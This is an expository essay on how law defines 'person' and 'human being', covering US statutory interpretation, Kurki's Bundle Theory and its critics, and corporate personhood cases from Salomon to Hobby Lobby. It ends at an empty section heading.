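# Legal definitions of person and human being, and the cases they do not settle

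## How the law uses the words person, human being and individual

In law, a person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name, and many persons in this sense are not human. US federal statutes treat a company as a person unless the particular statute indicates otherwise. In New York, an elephant is not a person for the purposes of habeas corpus, the court order that requires whoever holds a prisoner to justify the detention. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) wrote for the state's highest court that the order protects human beings, and so could not be used to move an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. Nobody in the case disputed that elephants are intelligent, but the court held that intelligence did not determine whether the order applied.

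William Blackstone, in *Commentaries upon the Laws of England*, a treatise of the 1760s, divided persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, by which he meant corporations. Human laws create artificial persons "for the purposes of society and government". The legal philosopher Visa Kurki still uses this division in *Legal Personhood* (2023), putting born human individuals in the first group and limited companies and states in the second. "Individual" is the usual statutory word for a natural person when the drafter wants to exclude companies. Many statutes also use "human being", a biological and moral term, but few define it.

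### A status, not a description

To call something a legal person is to state its legal position, as when we call it a resident or a creditor. The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, held that "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify". He compared it to calling a wine "dry", which nobody disputes on the ground that wine is a liquid. He also cited the common law, which called a son born outside marriage *filius nullius*, nobody's son. Judges used the phrase to mean that the boy lacked the rights of a son born in wedlock, though they knew he had a father.

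The law's power to decide who counts as a person becomes uncomfortable when it excludes something human. In *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp*, a guardian acting for unborn children asked New York's courts to strike down the state's new abortion statute. Judge Breitel (1972) accepted that a fetus is human and "unquestionably alive", but held that it was not a legal person. He wrote that whether to grant legal personality is a policy question, mostly for the legislature. He admitted that the process is circular, "because it is definitional": a thing has the rights of a person once the law accords it personality. Judge Burke, dissenting, answered that Nazi lawyers had made the same argument at Nuremberg, and that the right to life comes from a source above the state, so no legislature can remove it by definition.

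The two judges were partly answering different questions. Breitel accepted that one could fairly argue that law *should* follow nature, but he denied that this argument was already law. His view is hard to fault as an account of how courts and legislatures use the word, and the history that supports it also supports Burke's alarm. "Person" comes from the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. Gindis's *Legal Personhood and the Firm* recounts that Roman lawyers used the word for someone who could take part in a legal dispute. Early Roman law classed a slave as a thing, with no right to own property or start a legal action. Married women in Britain and the United States could not own property or make contracts in their own right until nineteenth-century reforms. Kurki notes, however, that Roman slaves could own property with their master's permission, and that an English husband needed his wife's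 consent to dispose of her land.

### How a definition clause works

"Person" has no meaning fixed by nature, so legislatures often define it. Many statutes have a definitions section. According to Georgetown Law's *A Guide to Reading Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (2026), definitions may appear in the section being analysed or near the front of the act, and some apply to a whole chapter or title.

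The US Congress has also defined terms for "any Act of Congress" in the first section of the U.S. Code, which is part of what lawyers call the Dictionary Act. There, "person" and "whoever" include individuals, partnerships, firms, societies, associations, corporations and other companies, including joint stock companies. Congress broadened the definition of "person" in this way in 1948, and the wording was still the same at the end of August 2026.

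The word "include" adds to a term's meaning without supplying a test for it. The same section says that "oath" includes affirmation and that "writing" includes printing and typewriting, but handwriting still counts as writing. Read the same way, the clause settles that a partnership is a person and leaves open the status of anything it does not list, such as governments, Indian tribes and rivers. For governments, there is a separate, long-standing presumption that "person" does not include the sovereign unless some affirmative sign shows that Congress meant otherwise. The United States relied on this presumption in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Inyo County v. Paiute-Shoshone Indians of the Bishop Community* (2003).

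The section also opens with an exception, "unless the context indicates otherwise". Britain's Interpretation Act of 1889 similarly defined "person" to include any body of people, incorporated or not, "unless the contrary intention appears". The legal historian F. W. Maitland remarked that he had not heard of the British clause having any effect. Dewey, who quoted the remark, thought that such a general definition comes close to abandoning the word, because particular statutes and decisions then have to settle each case.

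### Rowland v. California Men's Colony

The leading American case on the exception arose when officers at a California prison stopped giving free tobacco to inmates without money. A council that the inmates had elected to advise the warden sued. It asked to proceed *in forma pauperis*, which means without paying court fees in advance. A federal statute allows this for a "person" who swears that he is unable to pay. The council's chairman swore that the warden did not let it hold any funds. The federal appeals court decided that the council could qualify because it was an association, and the Dictionary Act makes associations persons.

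The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony, Unit II Men's Advisory Council*, Justice David Souter (1993) first read the word "context" in the exception narrowly, to mean the surrounding text and related Acts of Congress but not legislative history. He read "indicates" broadly, as a weaker condition than "requires". He also rejected limiting the exception to cases where the general definition leads to absurd results, because courts avoid absurd results anyway and the exception would then add nothing. He wrote that the exception is useful in the awkward case where Congress gave no special definition and the general one seems not to fit.

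He then found four signs that this statute meant individuals only.

- **Lawyers.** A court "may request" a lawyer for a person who cannot afford one, so Congress must have expected some applicants to argue their own cases. Artificial persons cannot do that. They may appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer, a rule that for corporations goes back to 1824.
- **Poverty.** The statute uses this word of the applicant. A company can be insolvent, but it cannot lack the comforts of life.
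- **The affidavit.** An association cannot take an oath. An officer can swear for it, but the threat of prison for perjury, which deters frivolous suits, does not touch the association itself.
- **Inability to pay.** The statute has no standard for when an organisation is too poor to pay, or for when a court should look past it to the money of its members.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three colleagues, dissented from Souter's opinion and thought the question much simpler. The applicant must be able to sue, able to make an affidavit and short of money. Thomas reasoned that an association can meet all three requirements, since it can swear through an agent, as it does everything else. He considered the remaining difficulties matters of policy, which Congress had settled by choosing the word "person", and thought the majority had let the exception "devour the rule". He accepted that the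 exception has a place, and listed statutes on marriage, jury service, drunk driving, kidnapping and other subjects where a "person" has to be human.

The argument from "poverty" is weak. California's own lawyer told the justices that he did not rely much on it, and Thomas could quote Justice Holmes describing a corporation as "no poorer" after it issued stock dividends. The argument from legal representation is better, although Thomas replied that an association that cannot argue its own case benefits less from the statute, which does not prove that it gets no benefit. Perhaps the strongest evidence for the majority is that Congress changed the statute's word "citizen" to "person" in 1959, and the only recorded reason was to help foreigners. The majority gave this history little prominence because of how it defined "context".

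Souter also had to explain *Wilson v. Omaha Tribe* (1979), in which the Court had held that a company could be a "white person". The statute in that case placed the burden of proof on a "white person" in a property dispute with an Indian. A company has no race, and Souter conceded that the adjective was one of the strongest signs imaginable that Congress meant individuals. But the statute existed to protect Indian land from squatters, who could have avoided it by incorporating, so the Court gave its purpose more weight than its odd wording. The Dictionary Act's list is therefore a starting presumption, and readers have to study a given section to decide whether "person" includes a company there. Even then they may disagree, as the justices did in Souter's case, which was decided five to four.

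### Human rights texts

Congress wanted a word wide enough to include companies, while the drafters of human rights instruments wanted a guarantee that no government could narrow to exclude some of its own people. Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law", and Kurki calls the legal personhood of born human beings a keystone of modern human rights law. Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty of 1966, repeats the guarantee almost word for word. Personhood is still a status that law confers, as Breitel said, but these texts oblige states to grant it to everyone.

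The American Convention on Human Rights (1969) reaches a similar result by definition. Under article 1(2), "person" means every human being. The word "means" makes the definition exhaustive, whereas "includes" would leave room for other entities. On that wording, the term covers every human being and excludes companies, with no exception for context.

None of the three texts defines "human being". Almost nobody needs the definition, since almost every case is obvious. When a case is not obvious, the Convention's rule that every human being is a person does not help a court decide whether something is a human being. Federal law in the United States goes slightly further. Section 8 of the same title of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2002, provides that "human being" and "individual" include infants born alive, but it too states only what the words include and does not fully define them.

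### Who must obey and whom the rule protects

In a legal rule, "person" can mean whoever must obey the rule or whoever the rule protects. Blackstone opened his account of persons with a similar distinction, between what is due from a citizen and what belongs to him. The federal civil rights statute known as section 1983 uses the word in both senses in a single sentence. "Every person" who, under colour of state law, deprives a citizen or "other person within the jurisdiction" of federal rights is liable to the injured party.

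*Inyo County* raised the question of whether "person" must mean the same thing both times it appears in the sentence. County officials with a search warrant had cut the locks off a storage facility at a tribal casino and taken employment records, and the tribe that owned the casino sued under section 1983. Both sides agreed that a tribe, like a state, is not a "person" whom others can sue under that section. The federal government argued that a tribe could not be a "person" who sues either, because a word that appears twice in one sentence should keep its meaning. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tribe on other grounds. It held that whether a tribe may sue as a "person" depends on the word's "legislative environment" and on the kind of claim. This tribe was claiming a sovereign's immunity from a valid warrant, which no private person has, and Congress wrote section 1983 to secure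 private rights. Justice John Paul Stevens (2003) agreed with the result but would have held that a tribe is a "person" who may sue, so that the same body can be a "person" in one half of the sentence and not in the other.

The Dictionary Act cases look less erratic given this distinction. In *Omaha Tribe*, the word "person" determined who bore a burden. So did "whoever" in *United States v. A & P Trucking Co.* (1958), in which the Court applied criminal rules on trucking to partnerships. A narrow reading in either case would have let businesses avoid the burden. In *Rowland*, "person" determined who could receive a benefit, and a narrow reading left that benefit intact for individuals. Souter explained the difference by the purpose of each statute and did not state a general rule about burdens and benefits. Such a rule would not hold everywhere, because under the antitrust laws cities are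 persons that can sue and, in principle, be sued.

The federal kidnapping statute has different requirements for offenders and victims. The offender is "whoever" seizes a person, and under the Dictionary Act "whoever" includes companies, but the victim has to be human. Human beings do not always have both legal rights and legal responsibilities. Kurki calls adults of sound mind active legal persons because they decide their own affairs and answer for what they do. Infants are passive legal persons: others administer their rights, and no court holds them responsible. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War were in something like the reverse position. Prosecutors could charge them with crimes, and they could appeal a conviction, while their owners held them as property.

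## What makes something a legal person

Legal persons differ so much that it is hard to see what they share. An infant can own a house but needs a representative to sell it, while a company can buy and sell houses but has no body for the law to protect. Most legal theorists have held that all legal persons have rights or duties, or at least can have them. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and rejected it in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). Other scholars have since debated his alternative.

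### The Orthodox View

Two early twentieth-century textbook writers gave well-known versions of the Orthodox View. John Salmond defined a person as any being whom the law regards as capable of rights and duties, and John Chipman Gray defined one as a subject of legal rights and duties. Salmond's definition requires only the capacity for rights and duties, while Gray's suggests that a person actually has them.

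Small differences in the definition of a legal person change who counts as one. If one right or one duty is enough, almost anything that the law protects or commands is a person. If at least one of each is required, infants are not persons, because they bear no duties. Definitions based on the capacity to have rights and duties are especially common in countries with civil codes. *Beyond Dualism(s)* (Folková 2024) cites the Czech Civil Code, which defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations and reserves both for persons. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went further and held that a person is the set of rights and duties itself. He treated "human being" as a biological term and "person" as a legal term for the norms that apply to a human being.

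The Orthodox View usually comes with the idea that everything is either a person or a thing and nothing is both. Lawyers often trace this idea to Gaius, who arranged his Roman law textbook of around 160 AD under persons, things and actions. Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, argues that Gaius was only organising his material, since he discussed slaves under both persons and things. The strict division grew out of the work of scholars who reorganised Roman law from the sixteenth century onwards. One of them, the German jurist Hermann Vultejus, seems to have been the first to write that slaves were not persons. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, later brought the German version of the idea into English legal theory.

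### What it means to hold a right

A definition of "person" in terms of rights depends on what "right" means, and the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld showed in 1913 that lawyers use the word for several different things. Kurki gives the example of Jane, who has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, although the neighbour may block the view with a tall fence. Jane's right is a *liberty*, which means that she does nothing wrong by looking, but nobody has a duty to preserve the view. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a *claim-right*, which is a right that corresponds to another person's duty. His claim-right to the money and Maria's duty to pay it describe the same relation.

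Hohfeld's analysis pairs every claim-right with a duty, but a duty can affect several people, and two theories compete to explain which of them has the right. On the *will theory*, the right-holder is whoever controls the duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right because he can choose to demand payment or release her from the debt. On the *interest theory*, the right-holder is whoever the duty typically benefits, so Ali has a right because receiving money is normally good for him.

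Ali has the right under both theories, but the theories lead to different results for a dog protected by a cruelty statute. The dog has an interest in not suffering, so it has a right under the interest theory. Under most versions of the will theory it has none, because it cannot demand that anyone obey the statute or excuse anyone from obeying it.

### The argument against the Orthodox View

Kurki starts from lawyers' shared belief that human beings who are born, alive and sentient are legal persons, that animals and fetuses are not, and that slaves were not. He then works out who would be a legal person if the Orthodox View were true.

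Under the interest theory, animals have claim-rights because cruelty laws forbid people to inflict unnecessary suffering on them, and this duty benefits them. If having a right makes something a person, farm pigs are already persons. *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, a chapter by Kurki that sets out the argument briefly, applies the same reasoning to fetuses. Laws against certain forms of abortion give them rights, so they would be persons too. Most lawyers reject both conclusions.

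Under the will theory, a newborn child has no rights, because it cannot demand that anyone perform a duty or release anyone from one. It has no duties either, so it would not be a legal person, although lawyers regard its personhood as beyond question and human rights treaties guarantee it.

The Orthodox View, the usual theories of rights and the lawyers' list of persons therefore cannot all be right. Kurki rejects the Orthodox View, but its defenders can try to reject one of the other two instead.

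One option is to relax the will theory so that a representative can exercise a right for its holder. For example, a parent can sue for an infant, who then controls the duty through the parent. *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood* (Hermansson, 2023) reports Kurki's answer, which relies on American pet trusts, where a trustee manages money for an animal's benefit. If acting through a representative is enough for an infant, it is hard to explain why it is not enough for a cat with a trustee.

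Another option is to say that cruelty laws regulate how people treat animals without giving animals any rights. Fasel acknowledges in *Shaving Ockham* that many lawyers in continental Europe take this position. It is perhaps the easiest way to save the Orthodox View. But a law against hitting infants also regulates how people treat beings that cannot enforce it, so defenders of this position would have to explain why only the infants get a right.

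The capacity version offers a third solution, since a legislature can protect animals without granting them a general capacity for rights. Kurki replies that such a capacity makes sense only in private law, where people acquire new rights by making contracts or suffering injuries. In criminal law, once a legislature has made it a crime to kill some being, declaring that it "can hold rights within criminal law" adds nothing. He also imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. Solveig has the capacity that the definition requires, but calling her a legal person would still be odd.

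### The Bundle Theory

Kurki models his theory of legal personhood on ownership, which lawyers often describe as a bundle of powers to possess, use, manage and transfer a thing. Someone can lack one of these powers and still be the owner. Legal personhood, in his view, is a similar bundle of *incidents*. No single incident is necessary or sufficient, and a legal person is something that has a large number of them. On this account, personhood comes in degrees and has no exact boundary.

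Kurki's division between passive and active persons applies to the incidents too. The last two in the table below are active. The others are passive, so an infant can have them. According to Kurki, human beings and companies have all or most of the incidents. The table applies his list to three cases.

| Incident | Infant | Adult of sound mind | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Yes | No, it has no body |
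| Benefiting from contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from being owned | Yes | Yes | No, it has owners |
| Standing, the ability to be a party in court | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victim status in criminal law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managing its own affairs | No | Yes | Yes, through its officers |
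| Legal responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |

The theory removes the conflict over animals because it allows them to have rights without being persons. If someone injures an infant, her representative can sue in her name, a court can award her damages, and prosecutors can treat her as the victim of a crime. A pig has some protection against cruelty, but usually none of these remedies. If a thing is something that people can own, it is also possible to be neither a person nor a thing, or to be both. An outlaw in medieval England or Sweden was neither, because he had lost the protection of the law but nobody could own him. A company is both, because its customers deal with it as a person and its shareholders own it.

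The list of incidents does not settle which entities can have them. Kurki thinks only beings that matter for their own sake can have claim-rights, and he identifies these with sentient beings, including most vertebrates and human fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy. In his view, a non-sentient entity, such as a company, can be a person only if it can act. Folková points out that these limits rest on a moral judgement, whereas the list of incidents is an analysis of how law works. A reader can accept the list without accepting the limits, which Banaś (2021) disputes in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?*

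### Slaves in American law

American slaves, who were property but could stand trial, are a hard case for both theories. Versions of the Orthodox View give opposite results. If one duty is enough for personhood, slaves were persons, because they had duties under criminal law. If a right is also required, they were still persons, because they could choose whether to appeal a conviction, and that choice counts as a right even on the will theory. If personhood requires a general capacity for rights, they were not persons, because they lacked that capacity and could not, for example, make enforceable contracts.

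Neither result describes the position of slaves well. Under the Bundle Theory, they had one active incident of legal personhood, criminal responsibility, and a small part of another, standing in court, but they lacked freedom from being owned. Kurki concludes that they were persons for the purposes of criminal liability and non-persons for most others. Fasel quotes the American animal rights lawyer Gary Francione, who had already written in 1995 that slaves were in law both persons and property.

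The case is less useful for refuting the Orthodox View, because it works only if slaves were not legal persons, which a defender can deny. Kurki's own history supports this denial, since Gaius listed slaves among persons and the contrary doctrine seems to date from Vultejus. *Animals, slaves, and beyond* (Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu 2021) examines Kurki's choice of starting beliefs and the role of values in that choice. Hermansson considers slavery and pet trusts marginal examples and doubts that they are relevant to explaining Western law today. He calls the whole argument tenable but weak.

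However, if we save the definition this way, by counting an American slave as a legal person, then knowing that someone is a legal person does not tell us whether another person may sell her. Most people who demand recognition as persons before the law want more than a status that leaves this open.

### Fasel's objection

*Varia* (2021), an issue of the legal theory journal *Revus*, includes six critical essays on Kurki's book, along with his rejoinder. In one essay, Fasel accuses Kurki of uncharitably reading two opponents, Francione and Steven Wise (another American animal rights lawyer), whom Kurki presents as followers of the Orthodox View.

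As Fasel shows, Wise wrote in 1998 that criminal statutes in some jurisdictions had already given animals claim-rights. Wise also insisted that animals were not legal persons, so he cannot have thought that every right makes its holder a person. He wanted animals to have "dignity rights", such as bodily liberty. Francione similarly separated the limited protections of welfare law from rights that treat an animal as an end in itself. Kurki had anticipated part of this argument and maintained in a footnote that Wise explicitly denies animals any rights. Fasel admits that Wise was not always consistent.

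Fasel has the better argument, but the dispute is about who held the Orthodox View, not whether it is correct. The Czech Civil Code still contains a version of the view, regardless of what Wise believed.

Fasel's own proposal, that a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* rights, is a more serious challenge. Fundamental rights protect basic interests. Other people's interests cannot easily override these rights, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. Infants have such rights, while animals and fetuses generally do not and slaves did not. The proposal therefore matches the lawyers' list of legal persons without needing nine incidents or a blurred boundary.

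Fasel's proposal works less well for companies. He points out that companies in many countries have a fundamental right to property. But if a constitutional amendment removed that right, a company would still make contracts and sue its debtors, and lawyers would still call it a person. The proposal also fits the usual view that slaves were not legal persons, but it doesn't explain why courts could try them.

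Fasel allows for some of this by suggesting that different areas of law may have different concepts of a person, with no feature common to all. Fundamental rights might define the person in public law, and the Orthodox View might be right about private law. He cites a 2020 decision of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court on a citizens' initiative to give fundamental rights to non-human primates. The Swiss Civil Code defines persons as holders of rights and duties in private law, and the court found that this definition does not apply throughout Swiss law.

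In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki accepts that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and draws clearer boundaries than his own theory. He mentions Fasel's proposal as an attempt to keep that simplicity, and offers a partial compromise in which anything with a right or a duty is a "legal subject", while "legal person" means something with the fuller status. An animal can then be a subject of animal welfare law without being a subject of contract law or a legal person. Fasel had already objected to this distinction in 2021, because lawyers in civil-law countries use the two terms as synonyms. The compromise also concedes a good deal to the Orthodox View, since it keeps that view's definition of "legal person" and applies it to "legal subject" instead.

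### Hermansson's objection

Hermansson agrees with Kurki that something can have rights without being a legal person, and adds Swedish examples. A limited company can have some rights and duties before its registration and after its dissolution, although the general rule in Swedish company law is that it cannot. But he rejects the claim that personhood has no necessary elements.

Some legal concepts work the way Kurki describes. Swedish courts decide who is an employee by weighing several factors, such as whether the worker must do the job personally and whether the contract bars similar work for others. No single factor is decisive. Hermansson argues that "legal person" is different, because every legal person he can find has some form of standing, can benefit from agreements and can own property. He also argues that a concept without necessary elements would be less useful in practice,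 because a lawyer who learned that an entity was a legal person could not infer any rights from that fact.

Hermansson proposes a concept of legal person with two layers. The core contains what an entity needs to take part in property law in a wide sense. It must be able to acquire, hold and transfer property by agreement, be liable when it breaks agreements or damages the property of others, and go to court over these matters. Hermansson thinks these elements are necessary and probably also sufficient. The outer layer contains elements that are typical but optional, including criminal responsibility, protection of life and body, and the ability to marry.

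Hermansson's argument is strongest for standing. Kurki gives no example of a legal person that lacks it entirely, and a legislature would seem to have little reason to create a person whose rights nobody could enforce. The requirement that a legal person be able to own property is less convincing. A legislature could protect an ape's life and liberty and appoint a guardian to sue on its behalf, without allowing it to own anything. Kurki had described a similar form of animal personhood as possible. Hermansson answers that a theory should not obscure how personhood works today to accommodate cases that may never arise.

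Hermansson does not discuss a further difficulty. Solveig can own property, make contracts and sue over them, so she has the whole core and would be a full legal person, even though anyone may kill her. The core has to leave out protection of life and body because it would otherwise exclude companies. Any definition that covers both companies and human beings will probably omit some of what human beings most need from the law. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* came out a month before Hermansson's article, so it contains no reply to the article.

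Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki never explains what we need the concept of legal personhood for. Kurki does say that the incidents belong together because they depend on one another in practice. For example, ownership is of little use to someone who can neither go to court nor send a representative. Fasel finds this explanation insufficient because it does not identify the purpose the incidents serve together.

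### Whether law's person has to resemble a real one

If, as Dewey held, "person" means whatever the law makes it mean, a legislature could choose any of these definitions. The Australian legal scholar Ngaire Naffine calls writers who share this view *legalists*. They regard the legal person as a construct and hold that an entity's ability to think or feel does not directly affect its status. Their opponents, the *realists*, believe that persons exist before the law does and that good law recognises them accurately. In a 2009 book that Kurki quotes, Naffine describes this dispute as the biggest intellectual and moral battle over the legal person.

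In a 2003 article she found three rival conceptions of the person in law. The first is purely formal and covers anything that can have a right or duty. The second is biological and covers human beings from birth to death. The third covers rational adults who can answer for their actions, and it fits criminal law best. An infant is a person on the second conception but not the third, and a company fits the first most easily. When American courts tried slaves for crimes, they applied something like the third conception, while property law disregarded the slaves' humanity.

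Kurki distinguishes three claims that a realist may make. The first is that only real persons *can* be legal persons, the second is that only they *should* be, and the third is that law has no concept of a person of its own and borrows the ordinary one. The first is hard to reconcile with the legal personhood of companies, unless companies are real persons too, as some philosophers think. The second is about what good law would be, and Dewey's account of the word "person" does not contradict it.

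Kurki answers the third with a comparison to the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". Judges may take the meaning of "cruel" from morality, but it is the Constitution that makes a cruel punishment unlawful. In the same way, a court that accepted a philosopher's definition of a person would still need legal rules to determine which rights a person has.

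## How companies are made into persons

A company becomes a legal person when a government office registers it. Founders in Britain once needed a royal charter or their own Act of Parliament, but since 1844 they have been able to file papers with a registrar instead. American states passed similar general incorporation laws during the nineteenth century. The registrar checks that the papers are in order, but not whether the company can think, has a conscience or has started doing business.

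### From registration to dissolution

In Britain, the founders give the registrar the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the names of its first shareholders and directors. The registrar issues a certificate, and the company exists from the date on it. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a company begins to exist when its founders file a certificate of incorporation with the state. As Gindis explains, both procedures create a separate person that can own property, make contracts and go to court.

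The company owns its assets, and the shareholders own only their shares. Because shareholders cannot withdraw their capital at will, the company can pledge its assets to lenders and outlast its founders. The separation can also hurt a shareholder. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), a landowner sold his timber to a company whose shares all belonged to him or his nominees, but insured the timber in his own name. After a fire, the House of Lords held that the insurers owed him nothing because the timber belonged to the company.

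Shareholders who have paid for their shares usually owe nothing more if the company cannot pay its debts. This protection, called limited liability, does not follow from personhood. Parliament introduced it in 1855, eleven years after setting up the register, and British founders can still register a company without it.

A company can act only through people, so the law treats some of their acts as the company's. A director who signs a contract within her authority binds the company, not herself. One person can act on both sides of a contract. Geoffrey Lee owned all but one of the 3,000 shares in a New Zealand crop-dusting company, ran it, and hired himself as its pilot. After he died in a crash, the Privy Council held in *Lee v Lee's Air Farming* (1960) that he had been the company's employee, so his widow could claim workers' compensation. The same approach applies to wrongdoing. In 1909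 the US Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of a railway, the New York Central, whose managers had paid a customer illegal rebates.

A company ends by dissolution. Usually, a liquidator sells the assets, pays the creditors in the order set by law and gives anything left to the shareholders. The registrar then removes the company from the register. Unlike death, dissolution is sometimes reversible. An English court can restore a dissolved company, generally within six years, and the law then treats it as if it had never stopped existing.

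### Salomon v Salomon

The leading case on the separation between a company and its owner concerned Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker who sold his business to a new company in 1892. The Companies Act 1862 required seven shareholders, so Salomon, his wife, his daughter and four of his sons took one share each. The company agreed to pay about £39,000, far more than the business was worth. Salomon took £20,000 of this in shares and £10,000 in debentures, which are documents recording a company's debt. Most of the rest went toward the old business's debts. The debentures were secured on the company's assets, so their holder ranked ahead of ordinary creditors. Salomon now owned 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and was the company's main secured creditor.

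The boot trade then suffered a series of strikes. Salomon borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip on the security of the debentures and put the money into the company, which failed anyway in 1893. After Broderip was repaid, about £1,055 remained, which Salomon claimed under the debentures. This would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, to whom the company owed £7,733.

The trial judge decided that the company was Salomon's agent, so he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also ruled against him, because it thought Parliament had wanted seven genuine participants, not one trader with six relatives. In November 1896 the House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Lord Halsbury found that the company, "that artificial creation of the Legislature", had been validly constituted, because the Act required seven shareholders but did not require them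 to be independent or to hold a substantial stake. The business therefore belonged to the company. He also found the agency argument self-defeating, since a company that did not really exist could not be anyone's agent.

The reasoning is hard to fault as a reading of the Act, and Salomon was not obviously a swindler. He had borrowed money to lend to the company, and by 1896 he was poor enough to bring his appeal as a pauper. The Lords thought the creditors had only themselves to blame, because they knew they were dealing with a limited company. That is a fair answer to a leather supplier who can ask for security or a higher price, but a much worse one to someone run over by a company's cart, who never chose to deal with the company.

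### Fiction, aggregate and real entity

Halsbury's phrase suggests the *fiction* account, which holds that a company exists only because the law provides for it and has only the powers the law gives it. Gindis notes that Pope Innocent IV called the corporation a *persona ficta*, a fictitious person, in the thirteenth century. The *aggregate* account holds that a company is a group of people acting under one name, and that its rights are really theirs. The *real-entity* account, associated mainly with the German jurist Otto von Gierke, holds that an organised group has a life and will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create.

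*Salomon* is hard to reconcile with the aggregate account. If the company had been only its members, the debts would have been mostly Salomon's. The real-entity account fits better with cases where a court must find a company's own state of mind. In *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), a fire destroyed a cargo of benzine on an unseaworthy ship, and the ship's owner, a company, could escape liability only if the loss had happened without its "actual fault". Lord Haldane held that the fault of the man who was the company's "directing mind and will" was the company's own fault.

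People often combine these accounts. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whom Gindis criticises, described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a centre for contracts between individuals, and also insisted that all rights ultimately belong to individuals. The first claim is the fiction account, and the second is close to the aggregate account. Dewey observed in his 1926 article that lawyers had used each theory to reach opposite results, and the American cases on companies' constitutional rights largely support his observation.

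### Constitutional rights, one at a time

The US Constitution does not mention corporations, so the Supreme Court has had to decide clause by clause whether they have its protections. It began with Dartmouth College, which George III had chartered in 1769. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to take control of the college by increasing the number of trustees from twelve to twenty-one and letting the governor and his council fill the new places. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic American statement of the fiction account. He wrote that a corporation is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", and that it has only the properties its charter confers, expressly or as incidental to its existence.

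The college still won, because Marshall held that its charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Justice Joseph Story added that a legislature could avoid this result by reserving, when it granted a charter, the power to change it later. States followed his suggestion and wrote such reservations into their charters and company statutes, and the recent campaign in Montana depends on them.

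*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) left open whether corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, although it is famous for ruling that they are. California let individuals, but not railways, deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their land. The railway argued that this violated the amendment's guarantee of equal protection to "any person". The Court decided for the railway on the much narrower ground that state officials had wrongly included fences in their valuation. But the court reporter, Bancroft Davis, placed a headnote, a summary with no legal force, above the opinion. It recorded Chief Justice Morrison Waite telling the lawyers, before they argued, that all the justices thought the equal protection clause applied to corporations. Davis had checked the remark with Waite, who left it to him whether to print it and noted that the Court had avoided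 the constitutional question.

Later courts cited *Santa Clara* as if it had settled the matter. The Court gave a reason in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining v. Pennsylvania* (1888), where Justice Stephen Field wrote that corporations are "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose". This is the aggregate account, which is appealing in property cases because a discriminatory tax on a railway takes money from its owners.

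*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) concerned political speech by a non-profit corporation. Citizens United had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on demand during the 2008 primaries, but a federal statute banned corporations from paying for such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Court struck down that ban by five votes to four, along with the wider ban on independent corporate spending for or against candidates. It left in place the ban on direct corporate donations to federal candidates.

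Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion depends less on corporate personhood than its critics often suppose. The First Amendment's free speech clause forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and does not contain the word "person". In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court had already reasoned that the question was whether a law restricted speech that the Amendment protects, not whether companies have the same rights as people. Kennedy followed this approach, though he also called corporations associations of citizens. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring, relied more openly on the aggregate account, arguing that individuals keep their right to speak when they speak together. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, quoted Marshall's description of the artificial being and wrote that corporations have no consciences, beliefs or desires.

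Scalia's argument works well for a small campaigning group whose members joined because they agree with it. It works less well for a large listed company, whose shareholders may hold their shares through a pension fund and disagree with the directors about politics. Kennedy answered that shareholders could correct abuses through the company's own procedures, but this assumes that they find out about the spending and have enough votes to stop it.

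In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the right came from a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which protects a "person's" exercise of religion. The Christian family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees, objected to a rule that made its health plan cover certain contraceptives. Justice Samuel Alito started from the Dictionary Act's definition of "person" and found nothing in the context to exclude companies. He then gave an aggregate reason, that protecting a company's religious freedom protects the human beings who own and control it. The ruling, again by five to four, covered only companies with a small group of owners.

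Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent used *Salomon*'s principle against the owners, although she did not cite the case. By incorporating, owners separate themselves from the company and escape its debts, so she asked why the separation should hold only when it helps them. It is a good question, and Alito did not fully answer it. Treating a company as separate from its owners when it owes money, but as sharing their faith when it is regulated, combines the advantages of two incompatible accounts of what a company is. A defender of the ruling can correctly reply that Congress may grant limited liability for one purpose and religious protection for another, but that reply no longer relies on a theory of what a company is. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined this part of the dissent.

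### Rights that companies lack

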